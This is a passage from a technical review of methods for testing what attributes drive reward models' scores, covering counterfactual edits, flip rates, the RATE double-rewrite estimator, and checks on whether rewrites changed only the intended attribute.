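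These problems affect the finding about v2 less than most. All the attributes within one profile are tested against the same margins, and every model received the same edits, so neither wide margins nor large edits can easily explain why v2's ranking of the attributes was so different. Margins could still explain a difference between two models' flip rates, and edit size could still explain a difference between two attributes within one profile.

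One advantage of counting flips over recording changes in score is that flip rates allow comparisons between models whose scores have different spreads, as long as the margins appear alongside them. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make every change ten times as large but would flip no preferences.

### Earlier explanations of reward functions

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) applies counterfactual explanations to reward functions in ordinary reinforcement learning, which score an agent's actions rather than its writing. Each explanation shows the user two short sequences of actions that begin in the same situation, with the average reward for each. In one example, a car that drives straight receives +4 and a car that swerves receives +2.

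Wehner and colleagues search for an alternative whose reward differs greatly from the original's, because their setting has no rival response and so no preference to flip. The alternative should also be plausible, short, close to the original and different from earlier examples, and it should start at a moment when the choice of action matters.

One study tested its explanations of a reward function in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network, used in place of a human user, learned from 800 explanations and then predicted the rewards for new sequences. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so the explanations conveyed part of the reward function but far from all of it. The network tended to learn most when the search for explanations gave a high weight to the difference in reward. A person might learn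 more from other kinds of example.

The car example also shows that a single contrast may not be enough to tell why a reward is lower. The car that swerves gets closer to the other lane as well, and either fact could explain the lower reward.

### When an edit does not flip the preference

An attribute can matter to a decision even when editing it produces a semifactual, which leaves the preference unchanged. For a question about betting on dog fights, v2 preferred a response that avoided answering. Of the 15 edits, the four that lowered this response's score the most concerned avoiding an answer, relevance, harmlessness and sensitivity. All but the sensitivity edit flipped the preference, so sensitivity counts as weakly relevant despite the large drop.

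The semifactual label also covers edits that moved the score in the wrong direction, a limitation Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. If an edit makes the higher-scoring response worse by human judgment but raises its score, the preference cannot flip, so the edit gets the same label as one that had no effect. In the dog-fight example, v2's score for the evasive response rose when GPT-4o added disrespectful language or incorrect information. These results are among the most worrying in the paper, and a table of flip rates would not show them.

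After noticing the problem in the scores, the researchers tested it more directly. They took 110 of the replies into which GPT-4o had inserted "the hell" and compared each rude version with its original. This comparison did not involve a rival reply, so the width of the original margin could not affect the result. The Pythia model preferred the rude version in 75 per cent of cases, v2 in 56 per cent and v1 in 51 per cent. With only 110 cases, the figures for v1 and v2 are compatible with indifference to the insult, which would still be a fault in a model meant to predict human preferences.

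Two stronger reward models with 8 billion parameters did better but still sometimes preferred the rude version. OffsetBias, which was trained on data designed to reduce biases, did so in 30 per cent of cases, and a Skywork model that ranked seventh on RewardBench at the time did so in 15 per cent. Little besides the insult can explain these preferences, but all the cases come from evasive replies to harmful or sensitive questions, so the rates may differ for other kinds of response.

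### When several edits flip the preference

Jiang and colleagues also use flips to argue that two models' shared preference can be based on different attributes. In their example, one response avoids giving out private information about a phone number, and the other tries to find details about its owner. Both v1 and v2 score the first response higher. The researchers made that response worse on each attribute and looked at the five edits that lowered each model's score the most.

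| Model | Five largest drops in score | Edits among these that flipped the preference |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness, informativeness | All five |
| v2 | Sensitivity, informativeness, helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance | Sensitivity and informativeness |

They conclude that v1 does not detect the privacy problem and scores manner and helpfulness instead, and that v2's preference therefore has a more trustworthy basis. The evidence for v2 is reasonable, because v2's preference for the safe response did not change when an edit made that response less relevant, and a less relevant reply may well still be better than one that exposes someone's details.

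The conclusion about v1 goes too far. The sensitivity edit, which concerns private information, was among v1's five largest drops and also flipped its preference. A narrow margin could also explain all five flips, since many modest edits would then be enough to reverse the ranking. The researchers chose this example because the order of the score changes closely matched both models' overall profiles, so it illustrates those profiles well but isn't independent evidence for them.

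If five edits each flip a preference, none of the five attributes can be the only reason for it. Each flip shows only that making the response that much worse in one respect was enough to reverse the preference. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) notes that people use counterfactuals about events in a similar way, such as saying that an accident would not have happened if it hadn't been raining. The rain may have been necessary for the accident, but so were the speed of the car and the bend in the road.

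The paper also points out that a counterfactual explanation assumes that nothing else relevant has changed, which no rewriter can guarantee.

Even a clean edit may not explain why one response beat the other. Suppose both responses are on topic, and GPT-4o rewrites the higher-scoring one to discuss something else. The preference will probably flip, which shows that relevance affects the model's scores. But relevance cannot be the reason the response won, because the other response was just as relevant. He and colleagues guard against this mistake by keeping only behaviours that are clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response. Jiang and colleagues edit all 15 attributes whether or not the original responses differ on them.

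An attribute can also matter to a preference even if editing it alone doesn't flip the preference. If a response leads by 2.0 points, an edit to its correctness that lowers its score by 1.2 points and an edit to its tone that lowers it by 1.1 are both semifactuals, because the response still leads after either one. But if the reductions are additive, making both edits would reverse the preference, so the two attributes together could account for the whole lead.

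A closer test of why a response won would change one feature only until it matches the rival response. If the winner is longer and scores 0.7 points higher, a tester could shorten it to the rival's length while keeping the content. If the lead fell to 0.1, length would account for most of the original lead, even though the preference did not flip. If the lead stayed at 0.7, length would not explain the win, even if cutting the response to a single word would flip the preference.

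## How can an attribute's effect be measured when the rewrites are imperfect?

A flip rate depends on margins as well as edits, so it doesn't measure how many points an attribute adds to a score. Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to do this, and published the full version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. A language model rewrites each response twice, first to reverse the attribute and then to restore it, and the tester compares the scores of the two rewrites. The comparison excludes the original response, the only text the rewriter hasn't touched, to avoid errors that simpler methods make.

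### Comparing average scores

The simplest method needs no rewriting. A tester takes a collection of responses, labels each one by whether it has the attribute (W = 1) or lacks it (W = 0), and compares the average scores R of the two groups:

naive estimate = average R where W = 1 − average R where W = 0

The groups usually differ in other ways too. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but takes 2 points off any film review that is full of typos. If 60 per cent of the negative reviews and 10 per cent of the positive ones are full of typos, the negative reviews lose 1.2 points on average and the positive ones 0.2. The naive estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is then 1.0, although the true effect is zero. Collecting more reviews makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error.

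A tester who knew about the typos could compare only reviews with similar spelling, as with matched pairs, but RATE doesn't require a list of such features.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a related result for panels of language models that act as judges. In their simplified model, two hidden factors affect the judges' scores, quality and a surface feature such as formatting. No number of scores for unedited answers is enough to tell which factor is which, but scores for edited versions of the same answers are enough if the edits change the surface feature without changing quality.

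### Three versions of the average effect

RATE aims at the average treatment effect (ATE), a standard quantity in causal inference:

ATE = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

E is the average over prompts and responses. Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response to the prompt x, with and without the attribute respectively, and are otherwise identical. The dataset contains only one of them, and a rewriter tries to produce the other, called the counterfactual response.

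A tester can also average over only part of the dataset. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers the responses that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers those that lack it. Both subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, so a positive number means the attribute raises the score.

The ATT and ATU can differ a lot. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for citing a source in answers to medical questions and nothing for citing one elsewhere. If 90 per cent of the answers with sources are medical, the ATT is 1.8. If only 30 per cent of the answers without sources are medical, the ATU is 0.6. When a quarter of all answers cite sources, the ATE is 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.9. A developer who worries that training will push a language model to add sources everywhere should look at the ATU, because it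 measures the effect of adding sources to answers that don't have them yet.

Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the ATT and ATU to agree, and the two estimates often differ for real reward models. This fits the earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that making good responses worse gave a different ranking of the attributes than making poor ones better.

### What goes wrong with one rewrite

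If a rewriter could change the attribute and nothing else, one rewrite per response would be enough. Write Re(y, w) for the rewrite of response y that gives the attribute the value w. The single-rewrite difference for one response is

- R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute
- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) if y lacks it

Averaging these differences gives an estimate of the ATE. In the sentiment experiments, GPT-4o was told to make the response positive or negative "but change *nothing* else", but it nearly always corrected typos too. The difference in score then includes the effect of better spelling, which can be large, since Wu and colleagues found that minor changes to the text could reduce leading reward models' accuracy to below chance.

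The direction of the error depends on whether the original response has the attribute. Suppose rewriting also fixes spelling, which raises every text's score by e points. For responses that have the attribute, the tester subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's, so the estimated ATT is e too low. For responses that lack it, the tester subtracts the original's score from the rewrite's, so the estimated ATU is e too high. If the two groups are the same size, these errors cancel in the overall average. They no longer cancel if one group has more typos to correct, which is the same kind of imbalance that biases the naive estimate.

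### Rewriting twice

RATE puts the rewriter's habits on both sides of the subtraction. The double-rewrite difference is

- R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute
- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Label each response by whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite each response so that the attribute takes the opposite value.
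3. Have it rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original value.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average the differences in each group to estimate the ATT and the ATU, then weight those two averages by the sizes of the groups to estimate the ATE.

The cost is modest. Both rounds of rewriting for 25,000 film reviews came to about $60.

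To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that do. One of these begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When asked to make the review start with a consonant, GPT-4o dropped the "It" and also corrected the spelling. The second rewrite restored "It was" but kept the corrections. The table gives the scores for this review and for one that starts with a consonant and has no added typos, along with the estimated effect of starting with a vowel.

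| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, many typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

For the misspelt review, the single rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, but the typos account for the whole difference. The double rewrite compares two correctly spelt texts and shows no effect. If these two reviews were the whole dataset, the naive estimate would be −2.4, the single-rewrite ATE −1.0 and the double-rewrite ATE −0.05.

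The second review also shows an off-target change that nobody would have thought to list. The review begins "My girlfriend", which GPT-4o changed to "An ex-girlfriend" to make it start with a vowel. The second rewrite says "My ex-girlfriend", so both texts that RATE compares include the break-up.

### What the theorem assumes

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the double rewrite measures the true effect. It divides a response into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may change (such as spelling). The theorem then makes two assumptions:

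- **Direction.** The rewriter draws the new ξ at random from a distribution that does not depend on W. Correcting typos satisfies this if GPT-4o is as likely to correct them when it makes a review positive as when it makes it negative.
- **Additivity.** The score is a sum, A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ), so changes in ξ add or remove the same number of points whatever the values of W and Z.

The proof is short. For a response that has the attribute, the expected double-rewrite difference is

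[A(x, 1, Z) + E(B)] − [A(x, 0, Z) + E(B)] = A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z)

The two E(B) terms are equal because the changes in both rewrites come from the same distribution, so they cancel and leave the true effect of the attribute on that response. If the scores are also bounded and the responses are a random sample, the estimates are right on average, and their error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many responses.

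Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions for imperfect rewrites to give a correct answer, and do not claim that real rewriters meet them. Additivity fails if, for example, a reward model scores detailed responses higher only when the formatting is neat. RATE would then measure the effect of detail in neat, rewritten text, which might be larger than the effect in the original responses. Such interactions complicate every method that changes one attribute at a time.

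The direction assumption also requires the first and second rewrites to behave alike. Suppose each rewrite corrects half of the remaining typos, and an uncorrected review loses 2 points for them. The penalty is then 1 point after the first rewrite and 0.5 after the second. The double-rewrite effect would be +0.5 instead of zero for a review that starts with a vowel, and −0.5 for an equally misspelt review that starts with a consonant. The ATE could still be correct if the groups were balanced, but the ATT and the ATU would both be wrong.

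*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had several language models paraphrase human-written texts 15 times in succession, and the results converged on a small set of recurring versions. This supports the idea that the rewriter pulls texts towards its own style. But it doesn't show that RATE's first and second rewrites are already alike, because RATE stops after two passes and changes an attribute each time.

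### Errors that a second rewrite cannot remove

RATE cancels off-target changes that go the same way in both rewrites, but not those that reverse along with the attribute. Suppose asking for a "more helpful" response adds 80 words and asking for a "less helpful" one removes 80. The reward model adds 0.5 points for helpfulness and 0.01 points per word. An unhelpful response of 120 words is rewritten as a helpful one of 200, then back to an unhelpful one of 120. The helpful version scores 0.5 points higher for helpfulness and 0.8 higher for length, so the double-rewrite effect is 1.3 points.

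Starting from a helpful response of 200 words produces the same two lengths in the opposite order, and the measured effect is again 1.3. A single rewrite also gives 1.3, so the extra step has removed none of the error. That figure is far too high for a tester who wants the effect of helpfulness at a fixed length.

A different problem arises when the first rewrite deletes something that the second cannot restore. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response lists five with their chart positions. The unhelpful rewrite reads "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a warmer introduction but no list, because the text it was given named no songs. The reward model ArmoRM scores the three responses 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. RATE's double rewrite therefore estimates the effect of helpfulness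 as 0.009, while the single rewrite estimates it as 0.043. The single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth here, because RATE compared two unhelpful responses.

This may not be rare. The paper also prints eight randomly chosen responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings for helpfulness, and labels seven of them helpful. Rewriting those seven to be unhelpful lowered ArmoRM's score by 0.038 on average. Rewriting them again to be helpful barely changed the average. Three scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. In two of the three that fell, the second rewrite was a chatbot's reply to the text, such as "Thank you for sharing your thoughts on this matter". Seven responses are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that RATE can understate the effect of an attribute that depends on specific content.

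An attribute may also not apply to a given response. One response to a question about folding clothes asked whether the user wanted them "always the same size" or "perfectly square". It had no clear sentiment, but its label in the dataset was negative. After two rewrites, these phrases had become "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". The researchers read samples of the rewrites to look for such cases, and say they kept only datasets where the attribute was consistently well defined.

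Shin and Sala instead use one edit per answer, discard the pairs that fail automatic checks on what the edit should have preserved, and treat any remaining off-target change as an error that has to stay small. They want to find and reduce the shared biases of a panel of judges, but their analysis applies more generally. The error in their estimate is at most proportional to the combined systematic and sampling errors divided by the size of the bias under study. More pairs reduce the sampling error but not the systematic one. Mediocre rewrites can therefore be enough to measure a strong bias, but measuring a weak one requires edits that change very little else. RATE can tolerate large off-target changes, provided that they go the same way in both rewrites.

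### Tests with a known answer

In the full version of the typo test, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelt words in reviews whose first letter is a vowel, and scored everything with FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3. The true effect of the first letter should be about zero however many typos there are. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

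This is good evidence that the second rewrite works as intended, although the test favors the method. GPT-4o corrects spelling when rewriting in either direction, and changing the first word of a review is unlikely to make it alter anything else in opposite directions. In one respect, RATE did better than the theorem guarantees. For one long review in the paper, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence and left dozens of typos in the rest. The leftover typos depend on the original text, contrary to the theorem's model of rewriting, but they still cancel because they appear in both rewrites. ArmoRM's scores for the two rewrites differed by only 0.0002.

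The second test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which the researchers treated as a reward model because it also takes a text and returns a number. Length should have little effect on whether a review counts as positive. They drew a series of samples, each with about 9,000 film reviews. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short, so naively comparing long reviews with short ones meant comparing positive reviews with negative ones.

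As length and sentiment became more closely linked across the series, the naive estimate rose steeply. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards while the double-rewrite estimate stayed level. This drift would be expected if rewriting shifts the classifier's score by different amounts for positive and negative reviews. In the balanced sample, those shifts are spread evenly over the long and short reviews and largely cancel. In the last sample, the long and short groups have entirely different shifts.

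For the third test, the researchers measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores for about 5,000 HelpSteer responses, and varied how often the helpful responses were also complex. The true effect is unknown, but it should not change with the mix of responses. The naive estimate grew as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased. The estimates from the two rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite's estimate varied less.

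Reber and colleagues suggest that such tests can show whether rewrite errors cancel, because an estimate with leftover errors would change with the correlation. This holds for errors that depend on the original text, such as typo correction, but not for the 80-word error. If the rewriter always adds 80 words for "more helpful" and removes 80 for "less helpful", the estimate will be 1.3 in every sample, so the line will be flat even though every estimate is off by 0.8. The first two tests could have exposed a constant error because the true effect was close to zero, but the third could not, and such an error is most likely when the attribute is helpfulness.

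### Length effects in real reward models

The researchers then applied RATE and the naive method to several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. They expressed each effect as a fraction of the typical spread in scores to make results comparable across models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

The result for length attracted the most interest, because researchers had often described reward models as biased towards long answers. The paper suggests that much of this bias may be an artifact of naive comparisons. Longer answers in an ordinary dataset also tend to be more thorough, so a difference in average reward between long and short answers partly reflects the extra content.

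The paper compares FsfairX with OffsetBias, a model that Jiang and colleagues also tested and that was trained to correct several biases attributed to FsfairX, including a preference for length. The naive estimate shows considerable improvement. RATE's estimate is lower, and its results suggest that the correction may also have led OffsetBias to penalise complexity. A developer who relied on the naive estimates could therefore have corrected a bias that was smaller than it appeared and introduced another.

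The printed examples show how the methods differ. One is an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching, taken from ELI5, a collection of questions with long, plain-language answers. The table gives its length and ArmoRM's scores.

| Version | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 0.113 |
| First rewrite, longer | 117 | 0.127 |
| Second rewrite, shorter | 56 | 0.138 |

Length appears to raise the score by 0.013 when measured with the single rewrite, but to lower it by 0.011 when measured with the double rewrite. Both rewrites are smoother than the original, and when the two smooth texts are compared, the shorter one scores higher. In eight other randomly chosen ELI5 answers, the single-rewrite effect of length is positive in all eight and averages 0.019. The double-rewrite effect averages 0.002 and is negative in three of them.

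Some of this gap may again come from lost content. When GPT-4o shortens a long answer, it drops details, and when it lengthens the result, it can only add words or invent details. In two of the four originally long answers, the score fell at both steps. This may still be a fair comparison for a tester who wants the effect of length alone, since padding should not raise the score. The comparison is harder to defend for helpfulness, where the gap between the naive and RATE estimates could partly reflect second rewrites that failed to make the response helpful again.

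The size of the edits may explain the result for sentiment. In one film review, the rewriter changed "some good performances" to "some poor performances", and then to "some outstanding performances". If it often overshoots like this, RATE compares reviews that are further apart in sentiment than those in the dataset, and would give a larger effect even if the reward model scored rewrites and original reviews in the same way.

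These estimates date from 2024 and 2025 and cover only a few models. Later tests have re-examined length with newer models.

### Why an average effect does not locate the boundary

Even a perfect estimate of the ATE does not show which comparisons an attribute would flip. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example about treatments and product changes. Each person's outcome is either good or bad without the change and either good or bad with it, and the four combinations are equally common. The average effect is zero, but the change harms a quarter of the people and helps another quarter.

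The same can happen to a reward model's scores. Suppose politeness adds 1 point to responses to complaints and subtracts 1 point from responses to coding questions, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The average effect of politeness is zero, but making a response polite would still flip the comparison if it answered a complaint and trailed by less than 1 point, or answered a coding question and led by less than 1 point.

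Even a large average effect flips no preferences if the margin in every comparison is larger. Predicting flips therefore requires the effect and the margin for each comparison, not just their averages.

One way to get closer to the boundary is to count preferences within the contrast pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs with RATE's double rewrite, then calculated the skew rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the attribute, instead of averaging the score differences. The table shows how far the skew rate can differ from that average for three imaginary reward models.

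| Effect of the attribute on the score | Average effect | Skew rate |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 for 90% of responses, −0.9 for 10% | 0 | 90% |
| −0.1 for 90% of responses, +5 for 10% | +0.41 | 10% |
| +1 for 50% of responses, −1 for 50% | 0 | 50% |

The first model almost always scores the version with the attribute higher, although the average effect is zero. The second has a clearly positive average because of a few very large gains, but it scores the version with the attribute lower nine times out of ten. The third also has an average effect of zero, and its skew rate suggests that the attribute makes no difference, although the attribute changes its score substantially every time.

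The skew rate describes the boundary only for comparisons between two versions of one response, so it does not show whether the attribute would help a response beat a different response. It also loses some of RATE's protection against rewrite errors, because the theorem concerns average scores. If an attribute has no effect but each rewrite randomly adds or removes a few tenths of a point, those errors cancel in the average, but the model still prefers one version in roughly half of the pairs. Where the true effect is small but consistent, the same noise pulls the skew rate towards 50 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison of the model's choices with human ones is safer in this respect, because people saw the same two rewrites that the reward model scored, including their off-target changes.

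A tester can learn more from the whole spread of effects. For people, Kallus can only set upper and lower limits on the share harmed, but a reward model can score both versions of every response, so the tester can see the spread directly, apart from the noise of rewriting. Rewriting each response several times and averaging the differences would reduce that noise, though any systematic error would remain. The tester could then group the effects by type of prompt and compare them with the score margins between real pairs of responses.

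Which number matters more depends on how developers use the reward model. If they use it to pick the best of several finished responses, a change in score that doesn't alter their order is harmless. RLHF uses the scores themselves, so an attribute that adds points can influence training even if it never changes which response ranks first. Reber and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how well an attribute's effect on the score predicts the behaviour of a language model trained with that reward model.

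## How can one tell that an edit changed only what it was meant to change?

Rewriting each response twice cancels some off-target changes, but not those that come with the attribute, such as extra words in every "more helpful" version. Testers therefore also have to check the pairs, preferably before seeing any scores, because otherwise they may be tempted to find fault only with pairs that give unwelcome results. A pair can pass one of the four checks below and fail another.

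| Check | How to do it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The intended attribute changed | Measure it with a program if possible. Otherwise ask a judge which version has more of it, without saying which is the original | A change in the right direction but of the wrong size |
| Length, tone, correctness and format stayed the same | Measure each in both versions | Any attribute that nobody thought to measure |
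| The text still reads naturally | Compare how predictable the two versions are to a language model, then read a sample | Fluent text that is false or off topic |
| People see the pair as the designer does | Show both versions to people who don't know the purpose of the test | Changes too subtle or technical for them to notice |

### Intended and unintended changes

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues show in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) how to do the first two checks with simple programs. They asked language models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and plot synopses, for example to make a text slightly more formal. Before and after each rewrite, they measured the text's length, reading difficulty, formality and variety of vocabulary, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a rewrite could be represented as a movement in a four-dimensional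 space.

Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the size of the rewrite's movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of its whole movement. It is 0 if the rewrite moved only in the requested direction. If the request is to raise only reading difficulty, but the rewrite raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3, the whole movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The orthogonality is then 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71.

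The median for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure, was 0.718. That figure probably overstates the problem for contrast pairs, because each request named three attributes and a wrong balance between them also counted as a side effect. But telling a smaller Llama model not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder text without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. It also missed the target by more when a request went against this link, such as a request for harder but less formal text (a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed the link). The attributes to check most carefully are therefore those that usually accompany the edited one in ordinary writing.

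An edit with few side effects may also have failed to make the requested change. In a simpler test with two attributes and one requested change at a time, Llama 3.1 8B returned the original text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases. These copies have no side effects, but they provide no contrast. The model's average orthogonality, the measure of side effects, was only 0.15, but its average error along the requested direction was almost as large as the requested change. Training the model to reduce side effects alone lowered orthogonality to 0.03 and increased the error in the requested direction by about half. Testers should report both orthogonality and error in the requested direction, and discard pairs in which the attribute barely moved.

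One remedy is to generate several rewrites and keep the one closest to the requested result on all the measured attributes. Choosing among four attempts per request gave Llama 3.1 8B a median orthogonality of 0.673, better than the 70B model's single attempts, but the score rose slowly with further attempts. Another remedy is to discard faulty pairs, as Shin and Sala do with their automatic checks. Their instruction to make a text more concise, for example, lists what must be kept, including the text's claims, sentiment and numbers.

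Discarding pairs can make the remaining ones unrepresentative. He et al. had GPT-4o add each suspected bias they had found to 500 rejected responses. They list six biases for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, which implies about 3,000 rewrites, of which 775 remained after checks on quality and length. If long or technical responses fail such checks more often, the results apply mostly to short and simple ones, so a tester should report what the checks removed.

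### Why a small distance does not guarantee a clean contrast

Researchers often measure the size of an edit as a distance. Word-level edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the text makes short and long responses comparable. Embedding distance is meant to capture differences in meaning. An encoder turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction.

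Suppose a 200-word answer says that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and an edit inserts "not" before "safe". The edit distance is one word, or 0.005 after dividing by length. The embedding distance may also be small, because each embedding summarises the whole answer. Inserting "quite" instead could produce equally small distances, but it would leave the advice almost unchanged, whereas "not" reverses it. Moving the last paragraph to the top produces a large edit distance but may preserve every claim.

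The two distances can also differ on which edits are smaller, and neither shows which attribute an edit changed. On the helpfulness data that Jiang and colleagues used, the older generator Polyjuice changed fewer words than their own method (0.48 versus 0.61) but changed the meaning more (0.40 versus 0.28).

Distances between the original and edited texts are better used for finding pairs to read. If an edit was supposed to add one polite sentence but half the words changed, something probably went wrong. For small edits, a tester can compare the negations, names and numbers in the two versions, then list the claims that each version makes.

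Even light edits need this check. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models essays that people had written in 2021, along with expert feedback, and asked for grammar edits only. The models still changed the essays' meaning significantly. Meaning may be easier to preserve in a short factual answer than in an essay with a personal argument, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model told to change only the grammar will do so.

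### Is the text still natural?

A reward model may give an edited response a low score because the text has become awkward. The usual automatic check is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and lower values mean more predictable text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. *iFlip* (2026), a method for generating counterfactual texts, uses GPT-2 to compute perplexity. It also measures embedding similarity and the share of edits that change a classifier's output.

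Perplexity can help detect broken grammar and strange word choices, but it cannot detect a fluent falsehood, and a rare technical term may raise the perplexity of a good answer. Low perplexity can also indicate a problem, because a language model's rewrite may be smoother than the human text it replaced. If the edited version is much more predictable than the original, the edit has unintentionally changed fluency. A tester should therefore compare the perplexities of the two versions and not just reject texts above some limit.

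### Rating the quality of a rewrite

A single rating can combine several of these checks, as it did when He and colleagues compared their anchored procedure with a plain request. A score of 10 meant a minimal edit that added or removed the chosen behaviour and preserved everything else. The judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, also graded random edits, which were made without knowing which behaviour to change.

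| Method | Additions, GPT-5-mini | Additions, GPT-4.1-mini | Removals, GPT-5-mini | Removals, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored to phrases | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |
| Plain request | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Random edit | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |

The judges gave random edits low ratings, which shows that they could recognise an edit that missed its target. This is weaker evidence that they would notice a small off-target change in an otherwise successful edit. Most anchored rewrites received a 9 or 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a clean edit from a nearly clean one, and He and colleagues report no human ratings for comparison. A harder test would be to add a known off-target change, such as a corrected spelling mistake or 30 extra words, to good rewrites without telling the judges, and see whether the ratings fell.

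The published examples include edits that changed more than intended. One edit was meant to make the answer to a reading question name the source of its information. It changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose by 1.20, but the edit had also made the noun plural and added a full stop. A tester can separate these effects with a control edit that makes only the accidental changes. If "FM systems." alone scored 0.80 above the original, for example, only 0.40 of the increase would be attributable to naming the source.

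Another prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the behaviour to add was answering directly before giving context. The original response suggested that cattle have wings before denying that they can fly. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly." at the front, which raised the score by 2.73. This addition answers directly, but it also gives the response a clear correct statement that it had lacked. To remove the behaviour from a passage, the rewriter moved a correct answer from the start to the end, and the score fell by 1.31. The removal better measures the effect of answering first, because both versions contain the correct answer.

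### When related models write, check and judge

Suppose GPT-4o treats confident wording as part of being helpful. If a tester uses it both to make a response more helpful and to check the edit, it will add confident wording and then rate the new version as more helpful. A reward model trained on similar judgments may also give the new version a higher score. The edit, the check and the score would all be consistent with a gain in helpfulness, even though the test may have measured the effect of confident wording.

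He and colleagues risk missing unintended changes when they build training pairs, because GPT-4o adds each bias and a second GPT-4o call checks the rewrite. The second call can catch accidental errors, but it relies on the same model's interpretation of the bias. Their ratings of the rewrites are more independent because GPT-4.1-mini did not write the text, but both models come from OpenAI.

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the evaluation of an edit depends on the relation between the model that wrote it and the model that judges it. Five writer models from the Qwen and Llama families edited news items, film reviews and sentence pairs to change the correct label, and 15 judge models decided whether the label had changed. Ninety people labelled 45 of the edits for each combination of dataset, writer and editing method. The judges that most often came closest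 to the human results belonged to a different family from the writer and had no extra training on the dataset. Judges with that training classified ordinary examples best but often did poorly on the edits.

Even the best judge's estimate of the share of successful edits differed from the human figure by 22.78 percentage points on average. No fixed correction would repair this, because the direction of the error varied between datasets. For the sentence pairs, people found that every sampled edit had changed the label, while the judges' estimates were 14 to 62 points lower. For the film reviews, most judges overestimated the share of successful edits. The size of these errors may not carry over to checks on response attributes, which measure something different.

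The results also suggest that models can misjudge their own work without favouring it. When Qwen2.5-7B judged sentence pairs it had edited with one of the two methods, its figure was 44 points too low, a larger error than any other judge made on those edits. A judge of the same type as the writer can share the writer's misunderstanding.

Adding more judges does not necessarily help, because they may share a bias. Shin and Sala took a majority vote of 20 small open models on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot responses. The vote matched the human choice only 51.7 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 64.6 per cent after they measured how the judges reacted to edits of features such as formatting and reduced the influence of those reactions. Their test is partly circular, because the model that wrote the edits, Llama 3.1 8B, was also on the panel.

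A better remedy is to repeat the test with different rewriters. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which studied whether rewriting hides an author's native language, used three rewriters and let no model classify a text it had rewritten. The same design would suit reward models. If the measured effect of politeness is +0.4 with one rewriter and −0.1 with another, the result depends on how each rewriter makes text polite, and averaging the two effects would hide this.

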